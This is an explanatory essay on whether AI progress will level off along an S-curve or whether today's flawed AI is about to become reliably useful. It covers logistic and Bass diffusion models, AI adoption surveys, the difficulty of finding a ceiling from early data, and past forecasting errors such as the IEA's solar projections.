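# S-curve arguments about AI progress, and whether imperfect outputs mean a technology is about to become useful

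## Two arguments about AI that rest on the S-curve

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. The total number of people infected in an epidemic follows one, because cases multiply while most people are still healthy and the total flattens when few are left to infect. Engineers and economists use the same shape to describe how a machine improves and how a new product spreads. Two popular, opposing arguments about artificial intelligence rest on it. One, called here the levelling-off argument, is that AI's rapid growth will soon flatten, because all rapid growth does. The other, the early-flaws argument, is that the errors AI makes today are the ordinary flaws of a young technology, and that it will soon be dependably useful.

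### The levelling-off argument

Most people meet this argument as the slogan "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids." An exponential grows by a constant percentage in each period. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds the slogan annoying but concedes that it is true, since every growing process meets some physical or practical limit. The writer swyx is more sympathetic to it in *Constance Crozier: Forecasting s-curves is hard*, recalling the loud essayists who explain exponentials to everyone else and then go quiet when growth hits "invisible asymptotes" (levels that a curve approaches but never reaches).

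In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The data covered 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Growth on the fitted curve was fastest on 6 June 2025, which would put AI on the upper half of the curve already. The researchers still call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts of it are. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. According to Alexander, the next model to appear departed from the fitted curve.

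A more recent form of the argument concerns scaling, the practice of improving models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Stanford's AI100 study found in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a news article for The Next Web. Even if that is right, it limits only one source of progress. Ge and colleagues themselves think that the gains from scale flattened around 2023 because of the cost, and that training models to reason step by step before they answer then kept growth going. Their preferred model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, and they conclude that exponential growth will stop if there are no further breakthroughs.

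Growth can also end because funding is cut. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) uses the American space programme as an example. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. An observer at that point could reasonably have expected a base on the Moon, but within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Carlini compares this to language models, where the cost of the most expensive training run rose from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later. Carlini expects some fundamental obstacle to turn up but admits to having no idea what it will be. No known law limits language models in the way that physics prevents a hot-air balloon from reaching the Moon.

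### The early-flaws argument

Shumer (2026), the head of an AI start-up, made the boldest version of the argument. *Something big is happening in AI* urged readers to try AI on their real work and not be put off by a poor first attempt, because "if it even kind of works today", they could be "almost certain" of near-perfect results in six months. Shumer's main evidence came from programming, where Shumer would describe an app, leave for four hours and return to find it finished.

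Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had given similar advice to people who build products. OpenAI calls the policy "model maximalism," according to *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (Lenny's Newsletter, April 2025). It means building for abilities that are only just emerging and not putting much work into getting round today's limits. Weil told teams whose product barely worked to keep going. Lenny Distilled, a page of extracts from the interviews, quotes him as saying, "Give it another couple months and the models are going to be great."

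This confidence usually rests on an analogy with older machines. "Every transformative technology begins with visible limitations," according to *Laughing at AI Won't Stop What's Coming*, an essay on the trend of sharing videos of AI mistakes. Early cars broke down and got stuck in the mud, horses sometimes pulled them out, and sceptics concluded that cars would not replace horses.

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued from measurements instead, in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). Schrittwieser compared the public mood to the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, arguing that people see AI make mistakes in programming or design and decide it will never do such work at a human level, even though AI doing it at all was science fiction a few years earlier. Extending METR's trend, Schrittwieser expected models to work alone for a full eight-hour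 day by mid-2026. That forecast came true on METR's own measure, which requires success only half the time.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in a 2024 book, "This is the worst AI you will ever use." In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) finds that this has been literally true ever since. As of October 2026, twenty models have held the lead after GPT-4, and 180 are better than GPT-4 was at its release.

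The line is true, but it proves less than people take from it. A logistic S-curve never turns down, so at every point on it, including the flat top, the technology is the worst it will be from then on. The line therefore gives the direction of change but not its speed. Mollick's own examples show how much the speed can vary. Over the same 30 months, AI went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics problems but stayed bad at long-form writing. It is also risky to call the improvement exponential. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* replies to an earlier Mollick essay that used the word eight times and supported it with several charts and six pictures of otters on aeroplanes. The pictures can show improvement, but they have no scale, so nobody can tell from them whether it is exponential.

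Harry McCracken replied to Shumer in Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think* and disputed his six-month figure. McCracken wrote that generative AI of every kind had been stuck in a "kind-of-works" era for years. The same day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had mixed up which cartoonists drew which newspaper strips, but it had also produced a critique of Shumer's essay that McCracken found startlingly good. One of its points was that programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the output quickly, so progress there may not carry over to law or medicine.

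### The logistic function

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the growing quantity at time t, and L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The number k sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the date of the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest. At t = t0 the exponential term equals 1, so y = L/2, which means the inflection point of a logistic curve comes at half the ceiling.

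Long before t0, the exponential term is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and y is very nearly L·exp(k(t − t0)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. Long after t0, the term shrinks towards zero and y sits just under L. The curve solves the equation dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L), so y grows at a rate proportional to its current size multiplied by the fraction of L that remains.

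The table compares an S-curve that has a ceiling of 100, k = 1 per year and an inflection point in year 5 with the exponential it resembles at first.

| Year | Logistic curve | Gain over the past year | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 271.8 |
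| 7 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 738.9 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 2,008.6 |

In year 2 the two curves are about 5% apart. By year 5 the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve, and by year 8 it is 21 times as high. Three exact readings would determine L, k and t0, but *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that a little noise in the readings can leave these parameters very uncertain.

The formula also means that a quantity past its inflection point can never double again, because it is already above half its ceiling. This makes "the inflection point is behind us" a much stronger claim than "growth is slowing". If the fit by Ge and colleagues were right, the length of task that AI could manage in June 2025 could never more than double.

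### Performance, adoption and benchmark scores

The y in the formula can stand for different things, and people in this debate often switch between them without noticing. A performance curve plots how well a technology works, such as the top speed of aircraft, against time or effort. An adoption curve shows the share of possible users who use the technology. A benchmark curve plots the score on a fixed test, from 0 to 100%, against time or underlying ability. Adoption and benchmark curves have to level off even if the technology keeps improving, because neither can exceed 100%.

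METR's tests illustrate how little a flat benchmark can reveal about performance. METR gives models a fixed collection of tasks, 170 of them in the version that Ge and colleagues used, ranging from small software tasks to research projects of about eight hours. It uses the successes and failures to estimate a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Mollick, the horizon grew from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours by April 2026, which is eight doublings. METR then announced that its current methods could no longer measure the horizon accurately.

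The difficulty is that the collection of tasks is finite. A model that can solve nearly all of them scores close to 100%, and so does a successor that is twice as good. A plot of the raw scores would be an S-curve that flattens at the top because the number of tasks is limited. Mollick mentions other studies in which the horizon might now be 17 weeks or more.

A steeply rising benchmark score can overstate AI's progress on real work, just as a flat one can understate it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

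Adoption is even less closely tied to technical progress. Most adults in rich countries already own a smartphone, so ownership there has little room to grow, but phones have kept improving. Mollick counts nineteen models better than the original GPT-4 that now run on a phone.

### The arguments as premises

Written out in full, the levelling-off argument needs four premises.

1. No growth continues for ever, so AI's growth has a ceiling. Hardly anyone disputes this.
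2. AI capability follows a single S-curve, and no new technique will start another when the present one flattens. The past record of AI and of other technologies bears on this.
3. The inflection point is near or already past. Measurements of capability test this, so far as early data can reveal an inflection point at all.
4. The ceiling lies below the level at which AI would do what people hope or fear. To test this one needs some knowledge of what drives the growth, such as data, computing power and money.

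The conclusion is that AI will level off before it matters very much. The slogan about exponentials and sigmoids supplies only one premise, that there is a ceiling, and the other three usually go unstated. Alexander objects mainly to the timing, since a curve that must bend some day need not bend "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis".

The early-flaws argument also needs four.

1. Technologies that became important had visibly flawed first versions. The history of technology tests this.
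2. AI's present errors are flaws of the same kind, which further development removes. The test is which errors have shrunk from one generation of models to the next, and which have stayed.
3. Improvement will remain fast on the task in question, and not just in programming. The measurements of capability that bear on levelling off bear on this as well.
4. The remaining gap is small, so that a tool which works some of the time today is months away from the threshold of usefulness, the success rate above which using it costs less than doing without it. Reliability on real work tests this, together with the cost of checking the output.

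The argument concludes that AI is about to become useful for tasks where it is still unreliable. (People already find it useful for many others.) Its historical premise is that successful technologies had flawed early versions. That doesn't show that a technology with early flaws will succeed, because many failed inventions had flawed first versions too.

The two arguments imply that AI is at opposite ends of the same curve, at about year 3 in the table for the early-flaws argument and about year 8 for the levelling-off argument. The gain over the past year is 7.2 in both rows, so the latest gain alone can't show which argument is right. The previous year's gain could, if real figures were as clean as these, because it would be 2.9 in the early-flaws case and 15.0 in the levelling-off case.

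The two conclusions are compatible, though. AI progress could flatten next year at a level already useful for a great deal of office work, or it could continue for another decade and still leave AI falling short on some tasks. Carlini describes a plateau of the first kind, in which models get cheaper and go into many more products without changing the future of humanity. Carlini would still call that a big deal. In March 2025, Carlini would not have been surprised to see that outcome within five years, or to see models beat human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five.

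## How use of a new technology spreads, and what the adoption of language models shows

An adoption curve must obviously level off, but its slow start and fast middle need more explaining. Researchers have given two main reasons: people differ in how much they gain from something new, and they copy each other.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist, drew on more than 500 studies for *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorts people by how early they adopt something new. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the early majority and late majority are 34% each, and the last 16% are laggards. Rogers got these percentages by assuming that adoption dates follow a bell curve, with most people near the average and few very early or very late, and dividing the curve at whole standard deviations. The running total of a bell curve is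 an S-curve, so the five groups describe the S-shape without explaining it. They also don't show how many years adoption will take.

In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches explained why hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that farmers had to buy every year, spread at different times and speeds across American states. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrid seed, letting the starting date, steepness and ceiling vary. Iowa's farmers started in the 1930s, and nearly all of them switched within a few years. Alabama's started about a decade later, switched more slowly and levelled off at a lower share. Griliches found that the steepness and ceiling depended largely on how much extra a farmer could earn from the seed. The starting date depended on the seed companies, which went to the biggest and densest markets first because breeders had to develop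 a separate hybrid for each region. For years nobody had bred a good hybrid for Alabama, so its late start was not evidence that hybrid corn was a poor idea.

The sociologists Ryan and Gross found in 1943 that even in Iowa, most farmers planted hybrid seed on only part of their land in the first years. The share of farmers using it was much higher than the share of land planted with it.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, put copying into an equation in 1969:

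dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the fraction who have not. Those who have not yet adopted do so at a yearly rate of p + qF. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt without any influence from earlier adopters, for instance because of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the rate rises as other people adopt. If p = 0, this is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1 and k = q, and adoption cannot start unless somebody has already adopted. If q = 0, earlier adopters have no influence, so adoption is fastest at the start and there is no S-curve.

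Across many past products, mostly household goods, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. At launch, then, people adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Once half of them have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.19, or 22% a year. New adopters are most numerous at the time

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

which here is ln(12.67)/0.41 = 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years after launch, when 46% have adopted. For a product launched alongside ChatGPT in November 2022, that would be early 2029. The date is sensitive to the inputs, though. Within the usual ranges, 0.01 to 0.03 for p and 0.3 to 0.5 for q, the peak can come anywhere between 5 and 11 years after launch.

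### A product that keeps changing

Bass's equation assumes that the product and the number of people who might ever want it are both fixed. This is a reasonable simplification for clothes dryers but a poor one for language models, because a new model takes the lead every few months. A better model can attract people who had no use for the previous one, which increases the number of potential users while adoption is still growing.

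Existing users also find more to do with the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The rise in messages is stronger evidence, because the task count includes every kind a person has ever tried and so can never fall.

Another difficulty is that Bass counted first purchases. Someone who buys a dryer has adopted it for good, but people drop subscriptions. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the average paid AI subscription lasts seven months in card data from PNC, an American bank. Surveys of AI record how many people use it now, so their figures can fall, but F in Bass's equation cannot.

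### User counts

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, up 200 million from two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report quoting OpenAI's Adam Fry. That is about one person in seven worldwide, four years after launch.

OpenAI announced 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February. *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian article citing The Information, reports that the number was still just short of a billion at the end of July, seven months behind the company's original plan. So ChatGPT gained roughly 100 million users in the six months or so to early September, then 200 million in the next two months. An S-curve fitted in the summer could easily have suggested that ChatGPT was close to its ceiling.

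Far fewer people pay for language models than use them. OpenAI said in early December that it had over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. In February it had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. In the United States, about 2% of households pay for a generative AI subscription, according to PNC's data, up roughly 155% in a year. Bank of America found about 3% among its own customers. OpenAI gave its December figures at a briefing on personal agents, which are programs that act for their users instead of just answering them. The figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, so they don't show how many people use the agents.

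### Surveys of workers

Two long-running American surveys track AI use at work, and their results were much the same until this summer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports how many employed adults aged 18 to 64 answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The newest result from that survey is in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The other survey, by the polling company Gallup, covers employed adults of all ages and AI of any kind. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports how many use AI at work at least a few times a year, and how many use it a few times a week or more. Gallup's earlier figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and two later reports, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

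| Quarter | Tracker: uses generative AI for the job | Gallup: uses AI a few times a year or more | Gallup: a few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 40% | 19% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 45% | 23% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 46% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 50% | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 52% | 30% |
| Q3 2026 | 40.5% | 53% | 32% |

The last row is puzzling. Between May and August 2026, the tracker's figure fell by almost five points, back to its level of late 2025, while both of Gallup's rose. The share of working hours spent using generative AI also fell, from 6.3% in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*) to 5.3%. Recent waves of the tracker's survey have each included about 3,500 workers. If the August wave was similar in size, sampling error alone would very rarely produce a fall of almost five points, but a change in who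 answered might. Harvard University gives no reason for the fall.

One bad quarter is weak evidence that adoption has reached a ceiling, particularly since an earlier dip was followed by growth. In November 2025 The Economist estimated from official data that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Over the next two quarters the tracker rose by more than four points and Gallup's broad measure by six points.

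The number of people who have tried AI at work may be levelling off, but people who already use it are using it more often. Between February and August 2026, Gallup's broad measure of use rose only three points, while frequent use rose four points from a much lower base. Daily use rose from 13% to 16%.

Surveys of the whole adult population disagree more. According to Pew Research Center figures reported by Gizmodo, 51% of American adults do not use AI chatbots at all. But *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% had used a language model in the past week in a May 2026 poll, up from 52% in early 2025. Edison Research at SSRS (2026) found the same rise in weekly use, but over three months. A forecast based on the Edison figures would therefore show growth several times as fast as one based on Rainie and Anderson's.

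The share of American adults who used AI on six or more days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The October wave described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) does not directly extend that series because its top answer is "5 or more days", and Epoch AI warns that new wording may change how people report their use.

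### Firms and tasks

Official business figures are lower still. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, compared with the tracker's 41% of workers in November (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Most of the gap could come from the difference between counting firms and counting workers. A five-person roofing company and a bank each count as one firm, and an employee can use ChatGPT for a report without the firm having adopted AI. The Census Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so its latest figures can't be compared directly with earlier ones. In the year before the change, the share of firms that had adopted AI grew by 68%.

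The most detailed evidence is about individual tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026), by the researchers behind the tracker, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have AI use above 50% among the people who do them. The highest share, 61.3%, is for reading documents to gather technical information. Adoption in Iowa followed the same pattern, with many farmers using the new technology on little of their land.

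### Factories and electric motors

A useful technology can take decades to spread, so slow adoption doesn't show that it lacks value. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

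The delay was largely due to the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The gains were much larger when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. This required a new factory, and many owners waited for their old ones to wear out. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the jump to the spread of these smaller motors. Electricity also got cheaper over those forty years, so the delay was partly due to the product itself.

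In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI, which they compare to electricity and the internet. They separate three processes that people often confuse. Researchers invent methods, such as language models. Companies turn methods into applications, such as the AI code editor that Narayanan gives as an example in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Then people and organisations adopt the applications and change how they work. Methods can improve as fast as research allows, but developers need time to make a product reliable, and firms and regulators need even longer to adjust to it. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also think benchmark scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic impact.

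One reply is that language models need very little new equipment. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and often put up a building, whereas an office worker in 2026 already has a computer and an internet connection. When OpenAI puts a better model into ChatGPT, people who use the app get it without buying anything. The speed of adoption supports this reply, since Harvard University estimates that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Slow effects so far also don't show that later effects will be slow, because the early part of any S-curve is slow.

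The reply works well for individuals and less well for organisations. In August 2026, 49% of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In May, among employees of organisations that had introduced AI, 65% said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. This looks a lot like factories using electric motors to turn their old shafts. Reorganising a business takes time even when the software is free, though it might take less if AI systems could do much of the reorganising.

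### What adoption can show about capability

People who keep using a tool when they are free to stop presumably find it worth the money and effort, so wide and repeated use is good evidence that AI has become useful for some tasks. Writing and search are probably among them, since Gallup found that 51% of employees who use AI use it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, compared with 16% for help with coding. Users can misjudge how much a tool helps, so measured success on real tasks is separate evidence. Asking ChatGPT a free question takes a few seconds, which can be worthwhile even if the answers are quite often wrong. A billion people asking free questions is therefore weaker evidence that AI is useful for difficult work than a much smaller number of firms paying for AI and building their work around it.

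Low use is harder to interpret. Sometimes it reflects a limit of the technology, as when the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finds nobody using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. But only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common method of predicting adoption from a job's content gives 61%. The researchers note that adoption falls short of such predictions in occupations centered on sensitive records, and that privacy rules and the consequences of errors are major concerns for some tasks. Adoption can also exceed predictions, as it does among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% of whom use AI, about twice the predicted share.

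The strongest reason not to infer AI's capability from its adoption is that people who do the same work differ in how much they use it. On almost every task, some workers use AI and most do not, though much the same models are available to all of them. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience explains more. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and the researchers think that learning how to use it is a real barrier. If they are right, use at work could keep rising for years even if the models stopped improving.

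## Why early data cannot show where growth will level off

AI performance, unlike adoption, has no known ceiling, so people who argue that it is about to level off usually have to infer the ceiling from the growth so far. Early growth contains almost no information about where that ceiling is.

### How slowly the bend appears

Dividing the logistic function, y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))), by the exponential that it resembles at first, E = L·exp(k(t − t0)), gives

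y/E = 1 / (1 + exp(k(t − t0))) = 1 − y/L

The S-curve falls below its exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. Measurements that could be wrong by a factor of two are therefore too imprecise to separate the two curves until the S-curve reaches about half its ceiling.

A logistic curve can climb quickly from a small fraction of its ceiling to half of it. Starting from a fraction a, the climb takes ln((1 − a)/a)/k, where k is the initial growth rate. If a quantity doubles every four months at first, k is ln(2)/4, or about 0.173 per month, and going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes ln(9)/0.173, or about 12.7 months.

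| Share of the ceiling reached | How much higher the exponential is | Months until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 26.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 17.0 |
| 10% | 11% | 12.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 8.0 |
| One third | 50% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 100% | 0 |

At 10% of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened only from 4 months to about 4.4. Few real measurements are precise enough to detect that change, even though the inflection point is only a little over a year away.

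More measurements help if their errors are independent, because such errors tend to cancel out. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* concedes that with enough points, one could eventually tell a logistic curve from an exponential. But an error that affects every measurement in the same way doesn't cancel. The growth rate k is also unknown beforehand, and an analyst who estimates it from the same data will get a slightly lower value, which hides part of the bend.

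### Many ceilings fit the same data

Well before the inflection point, the formula reduces to

y ≈ L·exp(−k·t0)·exp(kt)

The early data give the growth rate k and, from the height of the curve at t = 0, the product L·exp(−k·t0), but they don't determine the ceiling L and the inflection point t0 separately. A ceiling ten times as high fits just as well if the inflection point comes 2.3/k later (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). The table compares three curves with k = 1 per year and ceilings of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Their inflection points come at 5, 7.3 and 9.6 years.

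| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 4.95 | 4.98 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 668 | 1,673 |

In year 2 the highest figure is only 5% above the lowest, although the ceilings differ by a factor of 100.

The height of the ceiling affects the date of the inflection point much less than it affects the inflection point's height. With a doubling time of four months, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only about 13 months. Someone with good reasons to expect logistic growth and to place the ceiling within a factor of ten could date the inflection point fairly well, but those reasons would have to come from outside the growth data.

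In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), researchers used models of tumour growth to simulate 22 measurements from the first five days, then tried to recover the models' settings from those measurements. They could recover the growth rate but not the maximum size.

All of this assumes that growth is logistic, which is generous because the factor 1 − y/L in the logistic equation steadily lowers the proportional growth rate from the very start, so even early data contain some information about the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers a curve that only begins to slow, suddenly, when it reaches half its ceiling. Below that point the curve is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken there would not reveal its ceiling.

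Early data may not show where growth will level off when different things drive the early and late growth. For instance, the first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that if everyone else chooses products in a different way, you can't use sales to enthusiasts to predict how many other people will buy.

### What happens when people fit S-curves

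Constance Crozier's demonstration, the subject of swyx's post, used artificial data so that the right answer was known. Crozier added random noise to points along an S-curve, then repeatedly fitted an S-curve to them as more points became available. The early fits were very poor, and the fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, well into the steep middle of the curve. It became right only once the data had begun to level off.

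Sandberg and colleagues did something similar with a simulated epidemic, and their result is more worrying because the errors had a pattern. The fitted inflection point kept landing close to the date of the forecast. As the forecast date moved forward, the supposed inflection point moved with it, until the real one arrived. Anyone fitting S-curves to this epidemic would have announced over and over that growth was just starting to slow. (The inflection point that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI data was five months before their last data point.)

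Debecker and Modis (1994) give a useful rule for how much data is enough in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the amount of noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. At the halfway point, where the best estimate of the ceiling is twice the present level, a 20% margin gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 times the present level.

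That accuracy is respectable, but the conditions for it are demanding. A forecaster can't know that the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling. A good fit doesn't prove it either. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known growth models and found that how well a model fit the data was a poor guide to which model had produced them.

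Theodore Modis, a physicist by training, is highly sympathetic to S-curves and had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 of them to historical data by 2007. Yet in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and that noise makes the bias worse. Modis's remedy was to run several fits and keep the highest ceiling that seemed reasonable. Even with this correction, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis attributed the miss to bad luck, since it was within the expected margin of error.

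Another forecast in the same article was less accurate. Modis fitted an S-curve to the running total of Microsoft's revenue, adjusted for inflation, and thought the total might be about halfway to its ceiling. A total that follows an S-curve grows fastest at the halfway point, so yearly revenue would have been near its peak and about to decline. Instead, it rose from about $51 billion at the time of the forecast to about $282 billion in 2025, more than tripling after inflation. Modis had allowed for this by adding that a major change could turn Microsoft into a different "species", and the growth of its cloud computing business might be one. But that exception is hard to use in a forecast, because nobody knows beforehand whether such a change is coming.

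### Growth that outlasted the forecasts

Solar power is a well-documented case of people expecting growth to level off too soon. According to *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017), the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* reports projected that solar capacity would grow by 16% to 32% a year from 1998 to 2010, but it grew by an average of 38%. Over ten years, 38% annual growth multiplies capacity by 25, while half that rate multiplies it by less than six. Greenpeace, which supports solar power, also forecast too little growth.

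The International Energy Agency (IEA) outlooks published from 2002 to 2010 projected solar additions of 1 to 5 gigawatts in 2015. The real figure was 50, as Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) reports. Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, but academic work supports the general point. *Historical Variation of IEA Energy and CO2 Emission Projections* (Fazendeiro and Simões, 2021) examined 13 outlooks and found that they greatly underestimated renewable electricity. It also cites an earlier analysis by Metayer and colleagues, who found that the IEA assumed linear growth for solar and wind power when the historical data clearly favoured exponential growth.

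If total capacity grows in a straight line, yearly additions are constant, as they briefly are at the inflection point of an S-curve. By repeatedly forecasting straight-line growth in solar capacity, the IEA in effect kept placing the inflection point in the present. In 2018 it went further and expected yearly additions to decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world was then adding around 100 gigawatts a year. In 2024 it added about 593 gigawatts, according to a column by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer in pv magazine.

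The IEA was not fitting S-curves, so a faulty fitting method can't explain its errors. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, suggests in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA treated government policy as the main or only cause of growth, so it projected constant additions when policy was constant. That assumption left out the effect of production on cost. Every time cumulative production of solar panels doubled, the cost per panel fell by 20 to 25%, which made it easier to sell enough panels for the next doubling.

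IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* notes that the outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario that holds policy constant isn't wrong just because policy changes. But the IEA made the same mistake in market reports that were meant as forecasts. According to Carbon Brief, it forecast that annual additions of renewable capacity of all kinds would fall from a record 153 gigawatts in 2015 to 131 gigawatts in 2018. The world added more than 170 gigawatts in 2018.

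It is similarly hard to predict when falling birth rates will level off. A chart on Astral Codex Ten shows that the United Nations repeatedly expected them to flatten, but they kept falling. The UN's projection method, which Alkema and colleagues described in the journal *Demography* in 2011, helps explain this. It models the fall from high to low fertility with a pair of logistic curves, then assumes that very low fertility will partly recover, as it had in a number of mostly European countries. South Korea's fertility rate was already one of the world's lowest, but it kept falling, to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, before rising slightly in 2024. The UN's assumption was reasonable given the earlier recoveries, but those had occurred in only a few countries.

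### Growth that stopped early

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of predicting too much growth. In 1989 Intel predicted that its processors in 2000 would have a clock speed, the number of basic steps per second, of over 250 million (250 MHz). By late 2000 it sold a chip that ran at 1.5 billion (1.5 GHz). In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) admitted on Intel's behalf that the prediction had been far too low, and predicted 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Intel's desktop processors in 2010 ran at less than 4 GHz.

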